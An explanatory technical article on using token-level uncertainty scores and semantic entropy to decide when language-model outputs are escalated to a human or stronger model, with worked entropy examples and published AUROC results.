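# Token-Level Uncertainty as a Trigger for Escalating Model Outputs to Oversight

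## Token probabilities, entropy and escalation rules

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and before producing each one the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all the probability can fall on a single token, or it can spread over dozens. Developers often treat a wide spread as a warning and have the system escalate the output, which means passing it to a person or a stronger model before anyone relies on it. Token-level uncertainty refers to scores based only on these probabilities, without comparing the meanings of whole answers.

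A spread of probability across several tokens may indicate a mistake, as the practice of escalating on it assumes, but it also appears wherever there are several good ways to continue the text.

### Tokens, distributions and sampling

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a model correctly answers, "It opened in 1932". The table shows invented probabilities for that answer. It treats each word as one token, although real models often split long words and numbers, and it leaves out the full stop.

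| Token produced | Probabilities at that point | Surprisal (bits) | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | It 0.5, The 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| opened | was 0.5, opened 0.25, first 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| in | in 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1932 | 1932 0.5, 1923 0.25, 1931 0.125, 1933 0.125 | 1 | 1.75 |

Each row shows a next-token distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The system usually samples a token, drawing it at random in proportion to these probabilities. After "It", this model would continue with "was" half the time and "opened" a quarter of the time. The system adds the drawn token to the text and the model computes a new distribution, so each draw affects later ones. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most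 probable token. At higher temperatures, asking the same question twice can produce different wording or a different year.

### Scores for a token and for a whole answer

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one quarter has 2 bits. Token entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point, with each weighted by its probability:

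H = −Σ p log₂ p

After "It" the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. It does not depend on which token is drawn. If the system had drawn "1933" instead of "1932", the surprisal would have been 3 bits instead of 1, but the entropy at that point would still have been 1.75 bits. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty, which is a property of the whole distribution, from confidence, which is a property of one particular output.

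An escalation decision usually concerns a whole answer, so developers need to combine the values for its tokens. Mean token entropy averages the entropies over the T tokens of the answer:

mean token entropy = (H₁ + … + H_T) / T = (1 + 1.5 + 0 + 1.75) / 4 ≈ 1.06 bits

Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the system drew:

P = p₁ × … × p_T = 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0625

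The model would thus produce these exact words about once in sixteen attempts. Each further token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, so long answers tend to look uncertain merely because they are long. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the surprisals before undoing the logarithm:

perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal) = 2^((1 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 4) = 2

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) describes perplexity equivalently as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats instead of bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats) but leave perplexity unchanged. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for comparing uncertainty measures, includes all three whole-answer scores.

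Outside developers rarely see the full distribution. OpenAI and DeepSeek return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025), which groups the remaining probability into a single "other" category. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) drops the remainder and reports little difference when this is checked against the full vocabulary. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities it keeps so that they sum to 1. Two systems that report "token entropy" may therefore calculate it differently.

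### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, in the sense that matters for written answers, is variation in acceptable outputs that more knowledge would not remove. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two phrases about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so probability spread over several continuations reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many correct continuations, and even a model with complete information about the lake would spread its probability over them.

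Aleatoric variation can include differences in meaning as well as wording. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, where "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct. The paper treats ambiguity in the question as a separate source of variation, because asking the user what they meant would remove it.

In the bridge answer, the first two words contribute 2.5 bits of entropy and the year contributes 1.75. A reader who knows English and knows that a bridge opens only once can tell that the 2.5 bits concern phrasing and the 1.75 bits concern a fact, but the probabilities do not contain that information. If the model had split its probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 over three years, the entropy would have been 1.5 bits, the same as for "was", "opened" and "first". Dentan and colleagues likewise point out that entropy does not distinguish a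 split between two contradictory prices, "699" and "499", from a split between "an" and "the", which are compatible.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, gives a cleaner example using an ensemble, a group of models that perform the same task. Suppose an ensemble has ten models, and each gives two labels a probability of one half. In a second ensemble, five models are certain of one label and five are certain of the other. Averaging the predictions gives each label a probability of one half in both ensembles, with an entropy of 1 bit. Only the individual predictions show that the models in the first ensemble are all uncertain, while those in the second are certain but disagree. The usual calculation, which *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) applies to text, counts the average entropy of the individual models as aleatoric uncertainty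 and the rest of the averaged prediction's entropy as epistemic uncertainty. The 1 bit is therefore all aleatoric in the first ensemble and all epistemic in the second. A single model gives only one distribution, so this calculation can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Good calibration does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) proves that for a fully calibrated model, the mean entropy of its predictions equals the aleatoric part plus the epistemic part, but this does not determine the size of each part. The paper gives the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always returns the overall frequency of each token in the language, which is perfectly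 calibrated but uses none of the information in the context. The paper also shows that ensembles recover only some of the epistemic part, because models of the same size and design share errors on which they never disagree.

Ahdritz and colleagues instead compared a small model's predictions with those of a much larger model on the same text. Where the small model's probability was spread out and the large model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Such tokens tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms. The labels are rough because the large model has gaps in its own knowledge. Still, small classifiers trained on the small model's internal activations could predict the labels even among tokens with nearly the same entropy. The activations therefore contained information about the kind of uncertainty beyond what entropy provides.

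Low entropy does not mean that the real-world outcome is certain. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" in all ten trials. With the plain prompt, the entropy was about 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) say it is not obvious why a predictive distribution should indicate model error at all. They also argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" confuse the source of uncertainty with whether it can be reduced. For instance, clearer instructions to human writers can reduce variation in the data that is usually called irreducible. For escalation, the useful test is whether better knowledge of the subject would have removed the spread in the model's predictions.

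### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule consists of a score, a threshold and a reviewer. The system computes the score for each output, sends the output to the reviewer if the score passes the threshold, and otherwise accepts it. If the score is mean token entropy and the threshold is 1 bit, the bridge answer would go to review even though it is correct.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a full rule of this kind for content moderation, the screening of online material for hate, violence and other unwanted content. Their language model answers with a single digit, which stands for yes, no or one of two kinds of "inconclusive". A small statistical model then estimates the probability that the answer is correct from several features, including the entropy over the five most probable tokens, the gap between the top two and the language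 model's stated confidence. Answers whose estimated probability falls below a threshold go to a human reviewer. The threshold is the value that gave the lowest combined cost of mistakes and reviews on held-out data. Choice of wording can affect the entropy of free text, but it hardly affects the entropy here because each digit has a fixed meaning.

The reviewer can also be a stronger model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies systems in which a small model answers first and a large one takes over when needed, and describes token-level confidence as the established signal for that decision. The paper also distinguishes scores meant to find all of the small model's errors from scores meant to find only the errors that the large model would correct. Both models fail on the hardest questions, so a score can be excellent at finding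 errors and still send many of them to a reviewer that cannot correct them.

Token scores appeal to developers mainly because they require almost no extra computation. The model already computes token probabilities to generate text, so *ERR+* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, obtains token entropy with no additional inference compute. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report that most model-serving interfaces expose the top probabilities, and that their method needs one standard pass and no auxiliary language model. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings instead of tokens, requires several sampled answers to the same question.

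Pishehvar and colleagues work out what the extra samples cost. Let the small model produce k answers before each decision, let the system escalate a fraction r of the questions, and let one call to the large model cost γ times as much as one call to the small model. The average cost per question is then k + rγ, against γ for always using the large model, so the arrangement saves money only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

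If the small model is sampled ten times per question and a tenth of the questions are escalated, escalation saves money over always using the large model only when a large-model call costs more than 11.1 times as much as a small-model call. A token score needs only one sample, which lowers the threshold to 1.1 times.

### Error rates and AUROC

An escalation rule can fail by letting a wrong output through or by sending a right one to review. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rule escalates, and the false-positive rate is the share of right outputs that it escalates. (Bachar and colleagues count the other way round, with "positive" meaning that the system trusts the output.)

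Take seven answers, three of them wrong, with these invented scores:

| Score | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

A threshold of 1.5 escalates two of the three wrong answers and one of the four right ones, for a true-positive rate of 67% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The third wrong answer scored only 0.3, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it raises the false-positive rate to 75%.

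AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The seven answers form twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67.

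An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rate wrong answers as less uncertain than correct ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested token scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74, while perplexity over the same responses had 0.33. With a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, the two scores were nearly level at 0.74 and 0.72. A finding about one token-level score therefore may not hold for another, or for the same score on another model.

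AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are, which largely determines what share of escalated outputs are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a rule escalates 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The reviewer receives 40 wrong outputs and 190 right ones, so about five in six escalated outputs need no correction.

### The question and three positions

The dispute is over whether a wide spread of probability across next tokens shows that the model may be wrong, or only that the same thing can be said in many ways. One position, which builds on *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), is that a trigger should measure how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Another is that token probabilities work well when a system reads them at the tokens that carry the answer, such as the year in the bridge sentence. A third is that a trigger should rely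 on neither measure because uncertainty differs from risk. A model can give a harmful or false output with high probability, and can spread its probability widely where nothing is at stake.

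## The case that token uncertainty mostly reflects choice of wording

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gave an early version of the argument against treating token probabilities as a measure of doubt. It says that the log-probabilities of models like OpenAI's GPT-3 represent uncertainty over tokens, meaning ways of expressing a claim, and not "epistemic uncertainty over claims themselves". A person who says a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings such as "vaccine". When a claim has many paraphrases, they split the probability between them, so each can have a very low probability even if the model would never make any other claim.

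The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases of a claim. Lin and colleagues say in a footnote that this is sometimes feasible, but that the space of paraphrases for a complex claim is vast and hard to demarcate. If a sentence has ten places where either of two words would do, it has 1,024 wordings, and a model that is certain of the claim but indifferent between the words gives each wording a probability below 0.1%. Someone also has to decide which wordings still make the same claim, for instance when one adds a date or drops a qualification. Lin and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues (2021) paraphrased each answer by translating it into another language and back, then summed the paraphrases' probabilities. This improved calibration, but it required extra computation and could not handle questions whose correct answers can't all be listed.

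The problem was already known from multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked GPT-3 which nation in North America has the most people. GPT-3 assigned "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when "USA" was reworded as "U.S. of A.", it assigned "Canada" the higher probability. Choosing the most probable string therefore favours answers that have few paraphrases.

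Later work applies the argument directly to uncertainty scores. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), OATML, the Oxford research group behind semantic entropy, explains that plain entropy over sampled answers has worked poorly because it is high both when a model has "lots of different ways to say the same thing" and when it has many different things to say. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the same objection to token uncertainties, which mix uncertainty about an answer's meaning with uncertainty about its phrasing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, conclude that a model entirely certain of a correct fact can look highly uncertain because its vocabulary is varied.

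### The entropy identity

The argument has an exact form. Treat the model's whole answer as a random string, and suppose for now that each string has exactly one meaning. The joint entropy of string and meaning can be expanded in either order:

H(string) + H(meaning given string) = H(meaning) + H(string given meaning)

A conditional entropy such as H(meaning given string) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the second item. Anyone who knows the string knows its meaning, so that term is zero:

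H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string given meaning)

The last term measures paraphrase multiplicity, which is how many wordings the model has for one meaning and how evenly it spreads probability over them. The same derivation works for any property that the string determines. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) applies it to length and obtains H(string) = H(length) + H(string given length). Since entropies of this kind are never negative, H(meaning) cannot exceed H(string). *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states this as a lemma for meanings defined by groups of synonyms.

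In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings and 0.33 nats over the two meanings. The remaining 0.6 nats, approximately, or nearly two thirds of the total, come from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". If the second answer were "Rome" instead, the string entropy would still be 0.94 nats, but all of it would come from differences in meaning.

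To connect this with token scores, one more step is necessary. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, a paper on speech recognition, prove that the entropy over strings equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an output:

H(string) = expected value of (H₁ + … + H_T)

A string's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Token entropy is the average surprisal of the next token given the text so far, so replacing each token's surprisal with the entropy at that position leaves the expected total unchanged. That expected total is the string's entropy, so the token entropies of an answer add up, on average, to H(meaning) plus H(string given meaning).

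The token entropies along a path sum to the string entropy only on average, and the theorem requires that the string entropy is finite and that the system draws its outputs at random from the model's own distribution. The token entropies in the Sydney Harbour Bridge answer sum to 4.25 bits, but this is an estimate from one path, and an answer that began with "The" could have given a different sum. At temperature zero the system always follows the same path, and the sum along it can be far from the string entropy.

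The assumption that each string has one meaning is also an idealisation. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which outcome of a coin toss the string "probably heads" should count towards, and point out that realistic outputs describe many events at once. Where strings are ambiguous, H(meaning given string) is above zero and has to be subtracted from the right-hand side of the identity. String entropy can therefore understate uncertainty about meaning as well as overstate it. For example, a model that always answers "probably heads" has a string entropy of zero, even though it is expressing doubt.

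### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose two models are asked to name the capital of Australia. One always answers Canberra, using one of eight equally likely wordings produced by three two-way choices: "Sure" or "Certainly", "it" or "that", and "is" or "'s". The other always begins "It is" and then names Canberra or Sydney with equal probability.

| | Certain of Canberra | Split between two cities |
|---|---|---|
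| Possible answers | 8 wordings, probability 1/8 each | 2 answers, probability 1/2 each |
| H(meaning) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| H(string given meaning) | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| H(string) | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance of a correct answer | 100% | 50% |
| Decision at a threshold of 2 bits | escalate | accept |

A rule that escalates answers when string entropy is above 2 bits sends answers from the model that is always right to a reviewer and accepts answers from the model that is wrong half the time. Any threshold low enough to escalate the second model's answers also escalates the first's. Sequence probability has the same problem, since each correct answer from the first model has a probability of 1/8 and each answer from the second has a probability of 1/2, including the wrong answer "It is Sydney".

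Averaging over tokens does not reliably help. Ignoring punctuation, the first model's four-token answers have a mean token entropy of 0.75 bits, against about 0.33 bits for the second model. If the second model gave only the name of the city, without the predictable words around it, its mean would rise to 1 bit and the order would reverse, even though its doubt about the capital would be the same.

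Wording also affects uncertainty measures other than entropy. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, examines scores that place each sampled answer in a numerical space and average the distances between pairs. Like entropy, this average can be split into a part from differences within groups of answers that share a meaning and a part from differences between groups. The part within groups mainly reflects wording, and it can make the score high even when all the answers agree.

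### Which claim, which words, and what the claim says

Only part of H(meaning) indicates doubt, although the argument so far has treated all of it that way. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a study of biographies written by language models. The paper distinguishes three things that a model can leave undecided when it produces the next word.

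A model can be uncertain about the next token for three reasons. It may be uncertain which claim to make next. Partway through a biography, for example, it may assign probability both to giving the year someone graduated and to giving their field of study. It may also be uncertain which words to use, such as "art" or "painting", or what the claim should say, such as whether the field was painting, acting or sculpture. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that only this last kind of uncertainty is relevant to whether the claim is true, since reordering the claims in a biography, leaving one out or using a synonym does not make it less factual.

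In terms of the identity, H(meaning) itself divides. If each meaning belongs to one type of claim, which Fadeeva and colleagues also assume, then:

H(string) = H(claim type) + H(meaning given claim type) + H(string given meaning)

The same division applies to a single next-token distribution. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives "1951" a probability of 0.5, "sculpture" 0.25, "painting" 0.125 and "art" 0.125. The token entropy is 1.75 bits:

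| What is undecided | Alternatives | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim to make | a year or a field of study | 1 |
| What the claim says | sculpture or painting | 0.5 |
| Which words to use | "painting" or "art" | 0.25 |

The year in the bridge answer also had a token entropy of 1.75 bits, but all of that was uncertainty about the fact, compared with less than a third here. Removing the uncertainty about wording would leave 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit comes from a harmless choice of topic. Fadeeva and colleagues found a real example of such a choice in text from Vicuna 13b, an open model, where the candidates at one position were several years and "Norway", which does not contradict any of the years. To isolate uncertainty about the fact, they built a token score that leaves out uncertainty about which claim to make and how to word it.

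The boundary between wording and meaning depends partly on definition. "Art" is more general than "painting", so "painting" implies "art" but not the other way round. Fadeeva and colleagues count a more general term as another way to express the claim. *Semantic Uncertainty* counts two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other, and by that standard the 0.25 bits in the last row of the table would count as uncertainty about meaning. Estimating what share of the spread is wording therefore requires choosing a definition first.

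Harmless and harmful spread can occur in the same text. Dentan and colleagues contrast two splits from a single answer. The model split its probability between "699" and "499" after writing "and $1," and between "an" and "the" soon afterwards, following "$1,699 with". Of the nine claims in the answer, only the price was wrong.

Dentan and colleagues report that, when they examined outputs by hand, candidate tokens contradicted each other specifically where the model had made factual errors. This observation motivated their method but is not a measured rate. Candidate tokens also contradict each other only if they complete the same claim. If a shop sold one version of a product at $1,699 and another at $1,499, a model might reliably give the right price for each and be uncertain only about which version to mention.

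Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 arithmetic questions with one right answer, such as 512 divided by 8, and questions with many, such as a request for any prime number smaller than 100. They measured how closely the probability of an answer matched its chance of being right, using mean squared error in percentage terms, where lower is better. Their baseline was a constant probability chosen on separate training questions.

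| Source of the probability | Multiplication and division questions | Questions with many correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's probability for its answer | 10.4 | 37.4 |
| Constant baseline | 15.3 | 34.1 |

The model's own probability was more informative than the constant on multiplication and division, but less informative on questions with many correct answers, where it was much too low. Sharing probability among correct answers would produce this pattern. If a model is asked for a prime below 100, knows all 25 and treats them evenly, each gets a probability of 4%. Summing over paraphrases of "7" would not fix this, because "11" is a different correct answer.

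Wagner and Abend argue that even a model's uncertainty about what to claim, as opposed to how to word it, may not match uncertainty about the world. Language models learn from what people write, and people do not mention facts in proportion to how often they are true. For example, they cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. Training a model to give the best answer causes a different mismatch. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, so the model should give "heads" all the probability. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to report probabilities explicitly instead of reading them off its tokens.

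*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such a gap. It compares the entropy of a model's probabilities over a set of candidate words with the entropy of the exact posterior, the probabilities that the evidence justified. The correlation was about −0.001 for the raw word probabilities and 0.742 after the paper's calibration step, so the word probabilities evidently held useful information that their raw entropy did not reflect.

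### From the identity to escalation decisions

The identity proves that a high score need not mean the model is uncertain about its answer. The argument's supporters seldom stress that the identity also rules out a wide spread over meanings when string entropy is low. This holds as long as each string has a single meaning, because H(meaning) then can't exceed H(string). The model may still put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

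Variety in wording therefore causes false alarms directly, but it causes missed errors only by leading developers to raise the threshold. A developer who sees many correct answers sent to reviewers will tend to raise it, and once it is above 1 bit, an answer from a model split between Canberra and Sydney goes unreviewed.

The claim that token uncertainty mostly reflects choice of wording is an empirical one about a particular system's outputs, because the identity does not give the size of any of its terms. A model that must answer with a single digit, as in the content-moderation system of Bachar and colleagues, has almost no choice of wording. A model writing a free-form biography has a great deal, and only measurements on real text can show how much of it the model uses.

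Even a large amount of wording entropy would do little harm if it were the same for every output. Suppose each answer carried exactly 3 bits of it. H(string) would then always equal H(meaning) plus 3, so both scores would rank the answers identically and have the same AUROC. A developer who wanted to escalate answers with more than 1 bit of uncertainty over meaning could set the threshold at 4 bits over strings and get the same decisions. The problem in the Canberra example is that one model has 3 bits of wording entropy and the other has none. How well H(string) ranks outputs depends on how much wording entropy varies between them, compared with how much uncertainty over meaning varies.

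Token-level scores can differ even between correct answers to the same question. Hoche and colleagues point out that "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." state the same fact but receive different scores because they differ in words and structure. If escalation depends on a score based on the sampled tokens, one correct answer could be escalated and another from the same model accepted only because they were phrased differently.

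Research on multiple-choice tests gives reason to doubt that competition between wordings always affects decisions. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this competition by dividing each option's probability given the question by its probability without the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a text. The correction also changes the scores of options that are rare for reasons other than having paraphrases, so the gain on OpenBookQA does not measure the effect of paraphrases alone.

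*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between different wordings cannot change which option wins if the total probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With 0.5 on the leading option, 0.3 on the next and 0.15 on unlisted strings, the second option would reach only 0.45 even if every unlisted string were a paraphrase of it.

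Wording can also add to an output's entropy without changing whether the output is escalated. If a developer applies the same threshold to string entropy and meaning entropy, removing the wording part changes the decision only for outputs whose string entropy is above the threshold and whose meaning entropy is not. At a threshold of 2 bits, an answer with 5 bits of string entropy and 3 bits of meaning entropy goes to review under either score, although two fifths of its string entropy comes from wording.

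## The case for measuring uncertainty over meanings

The entropy over strings equals the entropy over meanings plus an amount that comes from wording, so a developer could remove the effect of wording by measuring the entropy over meanings directly. Semantic entropy is an attempt to do this. The system samples several answers to one question, groups answers that mean the same thing into meaning clusters, and computes the entropy over the clusters. A trigger based on semantic entropy escalates an output when the sampled answers differ in meaning, regardless of how much their wording varies.

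### Sorting answers by meaning

OATML's method usually starts by sampling ten answers from the same model, changing only the random seed. In its 2024 paper, OATML also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and used the semantic entropy of the other ten to predict whether that answer was correct.

The next step is to decide which answers share a meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and the method treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The system attaches the question to each answer before the test, because the word "Canberra" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. With the question attached, "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not entail "Canberra, founded in 1913", so the two answers would go into different clusters.

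The judge can be a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, or a small classifier that labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Either can mislabel a pair. OATML chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

The first answer starts a cluster. The system compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the later one joins that cluster, and if it matches none, it starts a new one. Checking one member per cluster is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that two answers equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if the first eight mean Canberra and the last two mean Sydney, the system needs only ten comparisons.

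### Two formulas

The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

P(C) = Σ P(s), over all strings s in cluster C

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C), over all clusters C

No system can list every string a model might produce, so it estimates the result from the k clusters in its sample. In the version that uses sequence probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1:

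P′(Cᵢ) = P(Cᵢ) / (P(C₁) + … + P(C_k))

semantic entropy ≈ −Σ P′(Cᵢ) log P′(Cᵢ)

The version that only counts samples replaces each probability with the share of the M answers that fall in the cluster, where nᵢ is the number of answers in cluster i:

P(Cᵢ) ≈ nᵢ / M

Counting how many sampled answers share each meaning works with any model that returns text, even if its developer hides the token probabilities. OATML calls this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the version that uses those probabilities.

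Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia. The counts and probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Times sampled | Sequence probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.28 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.16 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | 0.12 | Canberra |
| Canberra is Australia's capital | 1 | 0.04 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.15 | Sydney |
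| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.05 | Sydney |

Eight answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, so counting gives

semantic entropy = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

The entropy over the six distinct strings, with the same counts, is 2.45 bits. About 70% of it comes from wording.

The sequence probabilities of the Canberra strings sum to 0.60, and those of the Sydney strings sum to 0.20. The remaining 0.20 belongs to strings that did not appear in the sample. Rescaling the two sums to total 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and a semantic entropy of 0.81 bits.

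OATML also replaces each sequence probability with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long wordings do not count for less than short ones. A five-token answer with a probability of 0.04 then has a value of about 0.53. Two such answers in one cluster would add up to more than 1, so the rescaling is necessary. OATML concedes that this length adjustment has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

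The original formula in *Semantic Uncertainty* averaged the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities, giving an improbable cluster as much weight as a probable one. OATML reports on its website that weighting the clusters by probability gave much better results.

A score based on ten samples is noisy. A split of nine answers to one has a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits, so a rule that escalates above 0.5 bits needs at least two answers that differ from the rest. If the model's true probability of saying Sydney is 20%, ten samples will contain at most one Sydney answer about 38% of the time, and the rule will accept the output. More samples would reduce the noise but require more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian method for estimating semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples, on average, for the same performance.

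### Tests on short answers

*Semantic Uncertainty* tested the method on OPT, a family of open models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. It used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA contains questions about a passage that the model could read. These are the AUROC values for the 30-billion-parameter model:

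| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, ten answers to a question had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, so just counting the meanings worked fairly well. The advantage over string entropy was small (0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA), but it grew with the number of samples.

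The advantage also depended on temperature. Both entropies worked best at 0.5, where the answers were varied but still mostly sensible. At high temperatures on CoQA, string entropy did better than semantic entropy, because many answers were nonsensical and the software could no longer cluster them properly.

The paper's other baselines included lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share, and P(True). For P(True), the system shows the model a list of its own sampled answers, asks whether one of them is true, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". Semantic entropy beat both with the largest model.

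The 2024 paper found a larger advantage. OATML tested six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia articles, biology and medicine, Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered each question in a full sentence. Some of the datasets come with passages, but OATML left these out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference.

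| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and OATML suggests it might become more competitive when used with very capable models.

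Several things changed between the two papers, so it is hard to say why the advantage grew from about 0.02 to 0.10. Full sentences can be worded in more ways than the short phrases that answer most TriviaQA questions, and this would favour semantic entropy. OATML also says that software bugs made the earlier paper's results much worse than they should have been, and the formula had changed.

String entropy in these tests used the same ten samples as semantic entropy. The comparison therefore shows the value of grouping answers by meaning once a system has generated the samples. It does not compare semantic entropy with scores based on the tokens of a single answer, which require less compute.

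The basic procedure has changed little since. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, keeps the two-way entailment test and the entropy over clusters, and replaces only the model that judges entailment.

### Long answers

A biography can contain dozens of claims, so two biographies of the same person will rarely entail each other. Resampling each sentence does not solve this problem, because OATML found that a new sentence often covers a different topic, such as the person's family instead of their profession. The model is then uncertain about which fact to mention next, which is harmless. Fadeeva and colleagues separate this uncertainty about claim type from uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

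OATML's solution is to turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model breaks the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three new, short answers to each question.
4. The system computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the six results to get a score for the claim.

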